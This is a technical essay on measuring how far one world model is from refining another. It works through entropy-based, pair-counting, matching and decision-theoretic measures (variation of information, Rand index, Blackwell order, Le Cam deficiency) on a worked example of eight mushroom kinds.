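# Measuring how far two world models are from one refining the other

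## World models, refinement and cross-cutting distinctions

A world model is an agent's internal description of the states it can tell apart in its environment and how those states follow from one another. Two agents in the same surroundings can have very different world models. A forager's model of a wood divides mushrooms into edible and dangerous, a mycologist's divides them into genera and species, and a robot's may divide them in some way that has no name. One world model refines another when it keeps every distinction the other draws, so anything a person can express in the coarser model has an exact counterpart in the finer one. Often neither of two models refines the other, and it is then useful to ask how far either is from refining the other and what problems the gap causes.

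People use the term "world model" loosely. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the core of a world model to be predicting the next state from the current state and an action. They also point out that a computer-vision researcher may judge such a model by how good its generated video looks, while someone training agents by reward asks whether it improves performance at a task. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". The ambiguity matters little for comparing two models, because all of these systems have states of some kind, and we can ask which differences in the world show up as differences between a system's states.

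An agent can also have a world model that nobody built into it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs near-optimally on a varied enough set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption and gets a similar result for less general agents.

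An ontology is the set of kinds, states or variables that a world model uses. A programmer who writes a model by hand picks its ontology and understands it. A learned model may use an ontology that its programmer neither chose nor understands, so an AI system and its user can describe the same wood in terms that don't correspond.

### Partitions, and eight mushrooms

Refinement is easiest to define for the states alone, leaving aside how they follow from one another. A partition divides a set into non-overlapping cells and treats everything in a cell as the same. A deck of cards can be partitioned by colour, into two cells, or by suit, into four. One partition refines another if each of its cells lies inside a single cell of the other. Suit refines colour because each suit has only one colour, but colour does not refine suit.

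The next example has eight equally likely kinds of mushroom, numbered 1 to 8. A person sorts them by what happens to someone who eats them, and two models sort them in other ways.

| Sorting | Cells |
|---|---|
| The person (H) | tasty {1,2,3,4}, bland {5,6,7}, deadly {8} |
| Model A | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8} |
| Model B | {1,2,5,6}, {3,4,7}, {8} |

Model A nearly refines the person's sorting. Its first two cells lie inside "tasty" and its third lies inside "bland". But {7,8} puts a bland mushroom together with the deadly one, so A doesn't refine the person's sorting. The person's sorting doesn't refine A either, because its "tasty" cell contains both {1,2} and {3,4}, which A separates.

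Model B has the deadly mushroom in its own cell, as the person does. Its other two cells each mix tasty kinds with bland ones, so B does not refine H. H does not refine B either, because the person puts kinds 1 and 3 together and B separates them.

Two models cross-cut each other when each draws a distinction that the other lacks. Showing this requires two pairs of things. For A and the person, only the person separates 7 from 8, and only A separates 1 from 3. The word comes from philosophy of science. Khalidi (1998), in *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, uses parasites and insects as the example. A tapeworm and a flea are both parasites, and a flea and a fly are both insects, but neither category includes all three. Khalidi prefers "crosscut" to "overlap" because a broad category also overlaps with the narrower ones inside it, which is harmless.

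Some philosophers have held that natural kinds never cross-cut, and always nest like species within genera. If they were right, a clash between two sets of categories would be a sign that at least one of them was defective. Khalidi argues that cross-cutting is common in good science, and reports that Ian Hacking, who leaned towards the nesting view, had to account for poison, which cuts across vegetable and mineral and has its own science. Hacking answered that poison is a legitimate scientific category but not a "real kind". Even if he was right, a person choosing what to eat cares about poison, so a model that leaves it out has lost something, however sound its own categories are.

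Without other information, we should also expect two models to cross-cut. Eight things can be partitioned in 4,140 ways, which gives about 8.6 million pairs of different partitions. One partition refines the other in only about 2 percent of those pairs. Real models are not random draws, and refinement should be more common between two models that track the same world. But even sensible ways of simplifying the same description can cross-cut. In *Semantic Compression with Information Lattice Learning*, Yu and Varshney (2024) simplify a piece of music in two ways. Dropping the pitches leaves the rhythm, and dropping the spreading-out of the chords leaves the harmony. Each result is coarser than the original, but neither refines the other.

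### Entropy and the test for refinement

Information theory gives us a way to calculate with the definition. The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is the average number of bits needed to specify the value of X. It equals −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values. For example, the identity of one of eight equally likely mushrooms has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the average number of bits still needed to know X once Y is known. It equals the entropy of X within each cell of Y, averaged over the cells and weighted by their probabilities. For a randomly drawn playing card, H(suit|colour) is 1 bit, since a red card can still be a heart or a diamond, and H(colour|suit) is 0, because the suit determines the colour.

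A sorting counts as a variable too, whose value is the cell that the mushroom falls in. (The letter H is unfortunately doing two jobs here. In front of a bracket it means entropy, and on its own it means the person's sorting.) The claim is that A refines H exactly when H(H|A) = 0. Write out the average:

H(H|A) = Σ P(a) · H(H | A = a)

with one term for each cell a of model A. No term can be negative, so the total is zero only if every term is. A term is zero only if all the mushrooms in that cell carry the same one of the person's labels, which means that the cell lies inside a single cell of H. If that holds for every cell, A refines H. Conversely, if A refines H, then each cell of A settles the person's label, every term vanishes and so does the sum. One small caveat is that states with probability zero drop out of the average, so a model could confuse two things that never happen and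 still pass. With eight equally likely mushrooms the caveat is idle, and the cell {7,8} is enough to keep H(H|A) above zero.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, used this test in a little-read 1953 article to define what it means for one source of information to be richer than another, according to *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015). In *A Group Theoretic Model for Information*, Li and Chong (2007) explain that the test is equivalent to refinement of partitions. They also give another version, in which A refines H exactly when H is a function of A, meaning that a lookup table can take each of A's labels and return the person's.

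Comparing plain entropies cannot show that one partition refines another. A refinement always has at least as much entropy as the partition it refines, but a partition can have as much entropy as another, or more, without refining it. Li and Chong give an example with four equally likely states a, b, c and d, where one variable separates {a,b} from {c,d} and another separates {a,c} from {b,d}. Both variables have an entropy of 1 bit, but they carry different information. In the mushroom example, model B and the person both have cells of four, three and one, so their partitions have the same entropy of about 1.41 bits even though they cross-cut. Model A's partition has 2 bits, more than the person's, yet it does not separate bland mushrooms from deadly ones.

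### Goals stated in one model, a world described in another

Suppose the person wants a basket of tasty mushrooms with nothing deadly in it, and has a machine that uses model A do the picking. If A refined H, the machine could find each mushroom's cell in A, look up the person's label for that cell, and decide whether to pick it. But A does not refine H, and the table has no entry for {7,8}. Better forecasts in A's own terms would not help, because the machine could predict perfectly where the next {7,8} mushroom will come up and still be unable to decide whether to pick it.

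De Blanc (2011) described the problem early on in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, which considers an agent whose goal refers to states in an ontology it no longer believes. The problem also affects whether an AI system can answer questions honestly when the facts it represents have no ready equivalent in human categories.

The reference model is the one whose distinctions we want to preserve, in this case the person's. If a second model refines the reference model, every goal stated in the reference model can be expressed exactly in the second. If it doesn't, some cell of the second model overlaps two cells of the reference model, and any goal that values those two cells differently can't be expressed exactly. Refinement is therefore the right requirement when nobody knows in advance which goals will matter.

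Refinement can be more than a particular goal requires. A person who will eat anything that isn't lethal only needs to distinguish {8} from the rest. Model B makes that distinction, even though it mixes up tasty and bland. Model A looks closer to the person's full sorting, with three clean cells out of four, but it is useless to this person because it doesn't separate {8} from the rest. A value-relevant distinction is a difference between states that changes how good an outcome is, or which action is best, according to a given set of values. Which distinctions are value-relevant depends on those values, so the partitions alone cannot determine them.

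### Why yes or no is too strict

Model A fails the test because of a single pair of mushrooms. A catalogue of ten thousand kinds would fail whether one specimen was misfiled or the whole catalogue was in random order. Almost any two complex models will conflict somewhere, so the answer is nearly always "no" and rarely informative.

In science, a high-level model usually matches a detailed one only approximately. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the climate pattern El Niño as its working example. Earlier researchers had built a simple high-level model from detailed maps of wind speed and sea temperature across the equatorial Pacific. One of its states corresponded to El Niño, and the model's predictions were close to the actual outcomes but not exact. The ideal gas law is also only an approximate description of the molecules in a container of real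 gas, but it is extremely useful. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), which defined an exact relation between levels, already acknowledged that the mappings are only approximately correct in most real-life settings.

Exact tests are also unstable when the models involve probabilities. Computer scientists call two states of a random process bisimilar if they carry the same label and lead, with the same probabilities, to states that again match. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) notes that slight numerical differences can produce vastly different partitions of the states into bisimilar groups. Since people usually estimate the probabilities from data, noise in the estimates may determine whether two states count as bisimilar.

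The usual solution is to replace the verdict with a distance, but this does not always fix the problem. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) compares a fair coin with one that lands tails with probability ½ + ε. If each coin is tossed only until the first tails, the standard distance between them is ε/(½ + ε), which is 1/5 when ε is 1/8 and approaches 0 as ε does. If the tossing goes on forever, small differences accumulate, and the distance is 1, the maximum, for any bias. For example, if each tails adds a point and each heads subtracts one, the fair coin's score swings back and forth forever, while the biased coin's score tends to infinity.

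Conditional entropy reflects a small mismatch between two variables better than "common information", the most that one can work out from either variable separately. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* (2024) contrasts the two measures. Suppose two variables each have 1,024 equally likely values and always agree. Their common information is 10 bits, and the conditional entropy of one given the other is 0. If the second variable slips to a neighbouring value one time in a hundred, the common information falls to zero, while the conditional entropy rises only to about 0.08 bits.

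### Four questions for any measure

There are many candidate measures, and they were built for different jobs. Four questions help to sort them.

1. Is it zero exactly when refinement holds? A measure can fail this by missing a gap, as the difference in entropy does for model B and the person, or by reporting one where refinement is perfect.

2. Is it directed? A directed measure can give different answers for "A refines B" and "B refines A". If the aim is to preserve the person's distinctions, then whatever extra ones a model draws, such as A's between 1 and 3, should not count against it. A symmetric measure cannot make that allowance.

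3. Does it need a translation map chosen first? A translation map is a function, possibly random, from the states of one model to the states of another. The mushroom sortings need none, because both apply to the same eight kinds and one can simply compare labels. Many pairs of models share no such list. Someone then has to supply the map, and a bad score may be the fault of the map.

4. Does it weigh distinctions by what depends on them? Conditional entropy doesn't. If model A had confused a tasty mushroom with a bland one in its last cell, in place of a bland one with a deadly one, that cell would have added exactly as much to the total. Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, explain why this has to come from outside: refinement leaves many pairs of partitions unranked, and ranking them all takes an added objective, some account of what the information is for. Shannon's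 entropy amounts to choosing short messages as the objective. A person with a basket of mushrooms would choose a different one.

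## Distances between partitions, worked on eight mushrooms

H(H|A) measures how far model A is from refining the person's sorting, as the number of bits of the person's label that are missing from A, on average. Only the cell {7,8} contributes, because it contains one bland mushroom and one deadly one. Someone who knows only that a mushroom is in this cell needs 1 more bit to tell whether it is bland or deadly. The cell contains a quarter of the mushrooms, so H(H|A) = ¼ × 1 = 0.25 bits.

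A also separates some mushrooms that the person groups together. The reverse calculation measures how many bits someone who knows the person's label still needs, on average, to find A's. Tasty mushrooms, half of the total, split evenly between {1,2} and {3,4}, which leaves 1 bit. Bland ones, three eighths of the total, split two to one between {5,6} and {7,8}, which leaves 0.918 bits. The deadly one is always in {7,8}, which leaves 0 bits. So H(A|H) = ½ × 1 + ⅜ × 0.918 = 0.844 bits. These are extra bits that A has beyond the person's sorting.

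The variation of information, or VI, is the sum:

VI(X,Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X)

| Model | Missing bits | Extra bits | VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.844 | 1.094 |
| B | 0.844 | 0.844 | 1.689 |

B has more missing bits because two of its cells mix tasty mushrooms with bland ones, one in a ratio of two to two and the other two to one. By this measure, A is much closer to the person than B is.

Shannon noted in the 1953 article on information lattices that the sum behaves as a distance. In *Comparing Clusterings by the Variation of Information* (2003), the statistician Marina Meilă gave the sum its present name and used it to compare clusterings, which are partitions that an algorithm finds in data. She described it as the information lost and gained in changing from one clustering to another, and these two quantities are the terms of the sum.

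### Why it is a metric

A metric is a distance that is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical things, and is never longer by the direct route than by a detour. VI is symmetric by construction. It is zero only if both conditional entropies are, which means that each partition refines the other, and then they are the same partition. The detour condition takes one line, which *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* sets out:

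H(X|Z) ≤ H(X,Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) + H(X|Y,Z) ≤ H(Y|Z) + H(X|Y)

Suppose we already know Z. Finding out X and Y together then takes at least as many bits, on average, as finding out X alone. We can find out Y first and then X, and the second step takes no more bits on average than it would if we knew only Y. So finding out X from Z takes at most as many bits as finding out Y from Z plus finding out X from Y. Swapping X and Z gives the same bound in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the triangle inequality for VI.

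The inequality holds for each half separately, which is useful for chains of models. If one model is missing 0.1 bits of the person's labels, and a second model is missing 0.2 bits of the first model's labels, then the second model is missing at most 0.3 bits of the person's labels.

The common refinement R of two partitions X and Y is the coarsest partition that refines both. Its cells are the non-empty overlaps between a cell of X and a cell of Y. (Meilă calls it the join, and many other writers call it the meet.) R determines X, so H(X|R) = 0. Going from X to R adds only the information in Y that X lacks, so VI(X,R) = H(Y|X). Similarly, VI(Y,R) = H(X|Y). These distances add up to VI(X,Y), so R lies on a shortest path between X and Y. The path splits X's cells until both partitions' distinctions are present, then merges cells until only Y's remain.

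Both mushroom models happen to have the same common refinement with the person, namely {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7}, {8}. The leg from the person to that partition is therefore 0.844 bits for both. Their distances from the person differ only in the other leg, from the model to the partition, which splits one cell of A and two cells of B.

### Five conditions that single it out

Plenty of formulas would give a metric on partitions. Meilă (2005), in *Comparing Clusterings*, proved that VI is the only one that meets these five conditions:

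1. The distance is symmetric.
2. Going from the partition with every item alone to the partition with everything in one cell costs the same whether one goes directly or by way of any other partition.
3. The distance between two partitions is the sum of their distances to their common refinement.
4. If one partition only splits cells of another, the distance is the average of the distances inside each cell, weighted by the cells' sizes.
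5. The distance from a single cell to K equal cells is log K.

The mushrooms illustrate the proof. Conditions 4 and 5 fix the distance from the partition with every mushroom alone to the person's sorting at 4/8 × log 4 + 3/8 × log 3 = 1.594 bits. The distance from that same starting partition to a single cell is log 8 = 3 bits. The distance from the person's sorting to the single cell must then, by condition 2, be 3 − 1.594 = 1.406 bits, which is the entropy of the person's sorting. The same reasoning inside each cell gives conditional entropy, and condition 3 adds the two directions together.

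Meilă showed that the first four conditions leave little choice about the logarithm in condition 5. If the distance to K equal cells never falls as K grows, those conditions force the distance for K × M cells to equal the distance for K plus the distance for M, and only a logarithm meets both requirements. So no bounded distance can meet the first four conditions. The maximum VI between partitions of n items is log₂ n, which is 3 bits for eight mushrooms and about 13.3 bits for a catalogue of ten thousand, so a raw score means little without the size of the catalogue.

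Rajski's older remedy divides VI by the entropy of the common refinement. The result is still a metric and lies between 0 and 1. A gets 0.49 and B gets 0.75. But it fails condition 2, because a model that puts all eight mushrooms in one cell is at distance 1 from every other sorting, however coarse or fine.

Meilă's journal article *Comparing clusterings* (2007) presents VI to statisticians at greater length, and VI has become a standard tool. The uniqueness theorem gives less reason to use VI here than it seems to, because condition 1 requires symmetry. That is reasonable when the two clusterings have equal standing, but someone who wants to preserve the person's distinctions has no reason to require it.

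### Finer than the person, or coarser

A gourmet sorts the mushrooms as the original person does but keeps kind 1, a favourite, apart from the other tasty ones: {1}, {2,3,4}, {5,6,7}, {8}. This sorting refines the original person's. A child knows only which kinds taste nice and sorts them into {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8}. This sorting is coarser than the original person's and puts three bland kinds in with the deadly one.

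VI puts the gourmet and the child at the same distance from the person, 0.406 bits. The gourmet splits a group of four into one and three, while the child undoes such a split, and VI doesn't distinguish the two changes. Its two halves do: the gourmet has 0 missing bits and 0.406 extra, while the child has 0.406 missing and 0 extra. It would help to report both halves alongside VI, since they take no extra computation.

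The lost direction matters in applied work too. *Centered Partition Processes* (Paganin, Herring and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for grouping birth defects by mechanism when investigators have supplied an initial grouping. The method multiplies a candidate grouping's prior probability by e^(−ψd), where d is its VI from the experts' grouping and ψ sets the strength of the penalty. A candidate that splits the experts' groups, as the gourmet's splits the person's, gets the same penalty as one that merges them, as the child's does, if both are the same distance away. That may be fine if the experts are as likely to have split too much as too little, but it would be a poor choice for someone convinced that every distinction the experts drew was real.

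### Counting pairs

A much simpler approach is to count the pairs of mushrooms on which the two sortings agree, meaning both put the pair together or both keep it apart. *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) defines the Rand index as the proportion of pairs on which the sortings agree. Eight mushrooms make 28 pairs.

| Model | Pairs wrongly merged | Pairs wrongly split | Rand index |
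|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 21/28 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 16/28 |

"Wrongly" here means contrary to the person's sorting. Like the missing bits, the count of wrong merges is zero exactly when the model refines the person's sorting. The Rand index counts wrong splits together with wrong merges, so, like VI, it doesn't show the direction of refinement. For example, the gourmet and the child both score 25/28.

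*How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (2026) points out another weakness of the Rand index, which is that almost any reasonable clustering gets a value close to 1. Suppose two people each sort 100 kinds of mushroom into 50 cells of two, with no cell in common. They disagree about only 100 of the 4,950 pairs, so their Rand index is 0.98, even though the pairs they agree on are all ones that both people put in different cells.

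A Bayesian analysis produces many plausible partitions of the same data, and the statistician has to choose one to report. In *Bayesian cluster analysis*, Wade and Ghahramani (2019) choose the one with the smallest expected distance from the truth, and they compare VI with Binder's loss as that distance. With equal weights on the two kinds of error, Binder's loss is the number of pairs on which two partitions disagree, which is 7 for A and 12 for B. Like VI, it is a metric that adds up along refinements and through the common refinement.

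Binder's loss and VI rank splitting and merging errors differently. Suppose the true partition is {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8}. Putting every mushroom in one cell wrongly merges 16 pairs, and giving each its own cell wrongly splits 12, so Binder's loss rates complete separation as the smaller mistake. VI rates it as the larger one, at 2 bits against 1 bit for the single cell. Wade and Ghahramani prove that Binder's loss favours complete separation for any number of equal cells, find this counter-intuitive, and recommend VI.

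VI rates the single cell as closer to the truth than the partition that puts each mushroom in its own cell. That seems right for summarising data, since a reader who expects two groups gains little from eight. But the ranking is backwards for preserving distinctions, because the partition into eight cells refines every other partition and so loses no distinctions, while the single cell loses them all.

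The general form of Binder's loss has separate penalties for wrong splits and wrong merges, and setting the split penalty to zero makes it a directed measure. But B never has a lower loss than A, whatever the two penalties, because both models wrongly split six pairs and A wrongly merges fewer. B would have the lower loss only if wrongly merging 7 and 8 carried a larger penalty than six ordinary wrong merges, and the formula penalizes all wrong merges equally.

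### Correcting for chance

The usual response to flattering Rand scores is to subtract what chance would produce. The adjusted Rand index is

(Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index)

so a perfect match still scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. To find the expected value, one keeps the cell sizes of both sortings and shuffles the mushrooms among the cells at random. Sortings shaped like A's and the person's then agree on 17.6 pairs on average, and A's 21 becomes an adjusted score of 0.33. For B the average is 15.8 pairs. B's 16 is barely better than shuffling, and its adjusted score is 0.02.

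Adjusted mutual information makes the same correction for chance to mutual information, which is the number of bits two variables share, H(X) − H(X|Y). *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (2014) subtracts the expected value from the actual one, then divides by the maximum minus the expected value. A shares 1.156 bits with the person, against 0.727 expected by chance, and B shares 0.561, against 0.467. With the average of the two entropies as the maximum, A scores 0.44 and B scores 0.10. Correcting VI for chance gives an equivalent measure.

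Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, stress that the correction matters most when there are few items per cluster, as with eight mushrooms in three or four cells. But the corrected score depends on how chance is defined. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) considers other definitions, including one that draws both sortings at random from all possible partitions. Under that definition, A's adjusted Rand index falls to 0.25 for the same sortings, and B's falls to −0.28, from about as good as chance to clearly worse.

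Unequal cells also cause trouble. According to *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, they make the adjusted Rand index mostly reflect the biggest clusters. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) recommends that index when the reference clustering has large cells of equal size, and adjusted mutual information when it is unbalanced and has some small cells. The person's sorting is unbalanced, with cells of four, three and one, so the recommended measure is adjusted mutual information, which puts A well ahead of B.

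Neither correction makes the measure depend on the direction of refinement. The adjusted Rand index (with cell sizes fixed) is 0.73 for the gourmet and 0.77 for the child. The child scores higher despite being unable to tell bland mushrooms from deadly ones. Adjusted mutual information is 0.78 for both.

### Matching cells and counting them

The matching distance is the smallest number of items that must move between cells to turn one partition into the other. We compute it by pairing cells of one partition with cells of the other, using each cell at most once, so that the total overlap is as large as possible, and then counting the items outside the overlaps. For A, one best pairing is {1,2} with tasty, {5,6} with bland and {7,8} with deadly. The overlaps hold 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 of the eight mushrooms, so the distance is 3. For B, the best pairing is {3,4,7} with tasty, {1,2,5,6} with bland and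 {8} with deadly. The overlaps again hold five mushrooms, so B's distance is also 3.

Meilă finds this measure the easiest to interpret, because dividing it by the number of items gives the error rate under the best matching of labels. It is also coarse. Rossi (2018), in *Weighted paths between partitions*, gives a seven-item example in which two partitions are both at matching distance 4 from a third, although their distances from it differ under both VI and the count of disputed pairs.

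As a measure of refinement, the matching distance has a worse fault than coarseness. If model A is repaired by separating kind 7 from kind 8, it has five cells and refines the person's sorting, but its matching distance is still 3. Only one of A's cells can count as "tasty", so {3,4} and kind 7 count as errors both before and after the repair. The van Dongen metric, another of those Meilă analyses, avoids this by letting several cells match the same label. If each cell gets the label that most of its mushrooms carry, with ties broken either way, one mushroom is mislabelled for A, three for B and none for the repaired A. This count is directed, and the metric then adds the count in the opposite direction, which is three for either model.

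The lattice count needs no matching. It uses the common refinement of two partitions and their common coarsening, which is the finest partition that both refine. The distance, which Yu and Varshney take from an earlier paper by Rossi, is the number of cells in the common refinement minus the number in the common coarsening. For either model, the common refinement with the person's partition has five cells. The common coarsening of A and the person is {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8}, and that of B and the person is {1,2,3,4,5,6,7}, {8}. Both have two cells, so both distances are 5 − 2 = 3. Because the distance only counts cells, it does not reflect how different the two coarsenings are. A and the person both separate the tasty mushrooms from the rest, while B and the person both separate the deadly one from the rest.

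### A rare mushroom

So far every kind has been equally common. In a basket of 701 mushrooms, with a hundred of each harmless kind and a single deadly one, A's missing bits fall from 0.25 to 0.012, because someone who guesses "bland" for everything in {7,8} is right 100 times out of 101. B's rise from 0.844 to 0.964. Of the 245,350 pairs of mushrooms, A wrongly merges 100 and B wrongly merges 60,000. A's failure to separate the deadly mushroom now barely affects the score, though the mushroom is as poisonous as before.

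This happens because entropy weights each cell by its probability. Pair counts give rare items even less weight. Meilă shows that the distance behind the Rand index weights a change inside a cell by the square of the cell's share, so a cell with an eighth of the items gets a weight of 1/64. The matching distance also depends on the number of items. Only the lattice count is unaffected by how common items are, because its formula contains no probabilities, and it is still 3 for both models. A rare distinction therefore still counts, but it gets no more weight than a trivial one.

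If we assume deadly mushrooms are more common than they are, B can overtake A on missing bits and on VI, but only once their assumed probability reaches about 85 percent, with the seven harmless kinds sharing the rest equally. A probability that high reflects how much someone wants to avoid being poisoned, rather than how common deadly mushrooms are in the wood.

With the eight kinds equally likely again, the scores come out as follows.

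| Measure | A | B | Closer to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI, in bits | 1.094 | 1.689 | A |
| Rand index | 0.75 | 0.57 | A |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.33 | 0.02 | A |
| Adjusted mutual information | 0.44 | 0.10 | A |
| Matching distance | 3 | 3 | tie |
| Lattice count | 3 | 3 | tie |

Four of the six measures rank A ahead of B, and none ranks B ahead. Yet A merges mushrooms 7 and 8, putting a bland mushroom in the same cell as the deadly one, which could be dangerous for someone choosing what to eat.

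## Loss of value across decisions, on the same mushrooms

The distances between partitions don't depend on how anyone uses the labels. Another approach is to compare how well someone can make a decision with each model. A decision is a list of possible actions, with a payoff for each action in each state. The decision-maker sees a signal, such as the cell of A that a mushroom falls in, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff given that signal. The model's value for that decision is the average payoff the decision-maker gets.

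### Blackwell's theorem

Different decisions can favour different models. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. His answer depends on garbling, which means adding noise to a signal or merging some of its values in a way that does not depend on the true state. Suppose a paper strip turns red or green when pressed against a mushroom, and an assistant writes down the wrong colour one time in ten. The assistant's notes are a garbling of the strip's colour. If the assistant also looked at the mushroom, the notes might not be a garbling, because they could contain information the strip didn't show.

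By Blackwell's theorem, as presented in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017), one source is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. It is easy to show that a garbling can't be better than the original. Someone with the strip can imitate the assistant by miscopying one result in ten, then act as they would have acted on the notes, so the strip is worth at least as much as the notes. It is harder to show that if the second source is not a garbling of the first, the second is strictly better for some decision. The theorem covers all payoffs and all probabilities for the states, but *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues, 2018) points out that it also holds with the probabilities fixed, as long as every state has some chance of occurring.

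Refinement of partitions is the case without noise. If A refined the person's sorting, the lookup table from A's cells to the person's labels would be a garbling that merges cells and adds no randomness. Conversely, suppose some garbling turns A's cells into exactly the person's labels. Two mushrooms in the same cell of A give the garbling the same input, so it outputs each label with the same probability for both. Since the output is always the person's label, the two mushrooms must have the same label. Every cell of A therefore lies inside a single cell of the person's sorting, which means A refines it. So if A does not refine the person's sorting, no garbling of A's cells can reproduce the person's labels exactly, even with randomness.

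Blackwell's comparison is as strict as refinement, and Banerjee and colleagues note that most pairs of sources are not comparable under it.

### The largest possible loss

The statistician Lucien Le Cam turned Blackwell's verdict into a distance, called deficiency. It is the distance that remains between two sources after the best garbling of one to imitate the other:

deficiency = min over garblings q of ‖u − q·v‖

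Here u(k,c) is the probability that a mushroom is of kind k and the person labels it c. The model's source is v, and q·v is the result of garbling the model's cells into guesses at the person's label. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all pairs of kind and label.

For model A, a best garbling labels {1,2} and {3,4} "tasty" and the other two cells "bland". Only kind 8 gets the wrong label. The person assigns probability 1/8 to "kind 8, deadly" and the garbled model assigns it 0, while the garbled model assigns 1/8 to "kind 8, bland" and the person assigns it 0. The deficiency is the sum of these differences, 0.25. Model B gets at least three kinds wrong, so its deficiency is 0.75. For partitions, the deficiency is always twice the proportion of mushrooms that the best guess mislabels. This is the one-way count in the van Dongen metric on a different scale.

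The deficiency also measures a loss in payoff. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2021) defines the distance between two sources as the largest difference in value across all two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. A single person's decision is a game in which the opponent has only one move. For such decisions, the paper's theorem implies that the most anyone can lose by using v in place of u equals the minimum above.

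The loss can't be larger than 0.25 for any decision. Someone with A can guess the person's label and then do whatever the person would have done with that label. The probabilities of the combinations of kind and label then differ from the person's by 0.25 in total. Every payoff is between -1 and 1, so the average payoff differs by at most 0.25.

Each model's loss is as large as it can be when the task is to name the person's category, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The person's own sorting scores 1. Model A is right about seven mushrooms in eight and scores 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75, a loss of 0.25. Model B is right about five in eight and scores 0.25, a loss of 0.75.

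With noisy sources the worst decision may not be obvious, but a minimax argument shows that it exists. Suppose an opponent picks the payoffs to make the loss large, and the model's user picks the garbling q to make it small. If the opponent goes second, the best choice is a payoff of +1 wherever u is larger and −1 wherever q·v is larger, which makes the loss exactly ‖u − q·v‖. The loss is linear in the payoffs and in the garbling, so the minimax theorem applies and going second gives no advantage. The opponent can therefore fix payoffs in advance that make the loss at least the smallest value of ‖u − q·v‖, whatever garbling the user picks. Those payoffs define a decision for which u is better than v by that amount. If no garbling of v matches u exactly, the amount is above zero, which completes the hard half of Blackwell's theorem. Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, gives a short proof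 along these lines and shows how to calculate deficiency by linear programming, a standard method that handles much larger problems than eight mushrooms.

Deficiency is directed, but the value-based distance takes the larger of the two directions, so it also counts the value lost by using the person's sorting in place of a model's. Someone who has to tell {1,2} from {3,4} would do badly with the person's sorting, and could lose up to 0.75 by using it in place of A. The loss from using it in place of B can also reach 0.75. If payoffs can depend on the kind of mushroom, the two-way distance from the person is 0.75 for both models. The one-way figures, 0.25 and 0.75, are the right ones for measuring how well the models preserve the person's distinctions.

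Le Cam's original definition used the worst state, where the formula above uses an average over states. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, shows that the worst-state version equals the largest loss when the opponent can pick the probabilities of the states as well as the payoffs, with payoffs running from 0 to 1. Rare mushrooms are then no longer a problem, since the opponent can make the deadly kind as common as any other, but the measure becomes almost as strict as a yes-or-no test. Whoever uses A can do no better with {7,8} than to guess "bland" half the time and "deadly" half the time, which is wrong with probability ½ for either kind. B's two mixed cells also give ½, so the models tie. Any partition with a cell that mixes two of the person's categories scores at least ½, even if it misfiles only one specimen in ten thousand. *Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information*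 (2023) favors an average when the state is itself a random variable, as it is for someone picking mushrooms.

### Three decisions

Suppose the person now wants to eat the safe mushrooms and leave the deadly ones, with +1 for each right choice and −1 for each wrong one. The person's sorting earns 1 on average. Model A gets the first six kinds right, but its cell {7,8} contains one kind to eat and one to leave, so either choice there averages 0, and A earns 0.75 overall. Model B separates the deadly mushroom from the rest, which is enough for this task, so it also earns 1.

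A host might want to serve only the tasty mushrooms, and the payoffs are the same. A is perfect for this because its cells never mix tasty mushrooms with other kinds, but B does badly.

| Decision | Person's sorting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the category | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Eat the safe, leave the deadly | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Serve only the tasty | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Model A has fewer missing bits than B, predicts the person's category more often and has a smaller worst-case loss. But B is better for someone who mainly wants to avoid being poisoned, and it loses no value in that case.

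In the table, a model loses nothing on a decision exactly when each of its cells has an action that is best for every mushroom in it. A cell that merges 7 with 8 has no such action for the eating decision, so the distinction between 7 and 8 is value-relevant to that decision, but the one between 1 and 5 is not.

The loss depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that eating a safe mushroom is worth one meal, leaving a mushroom is worth nothing, and eating the deadly one is as bad as losing 1,000 meals. Someone who knows what is in {7,8} will leave both mushrooms alone. Using A then loses them one meal for every eight mushrooms, and the loss would be the same if poisoning were as bad as losing a million meals. In general, a careful user of a merged cell loses only the smaller of the two mistakes' average losses. A is much more dangerous to someone who takes {7,8} for an ordinary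 bland cell, or who is starving and can't leave any mushroom uneaten.

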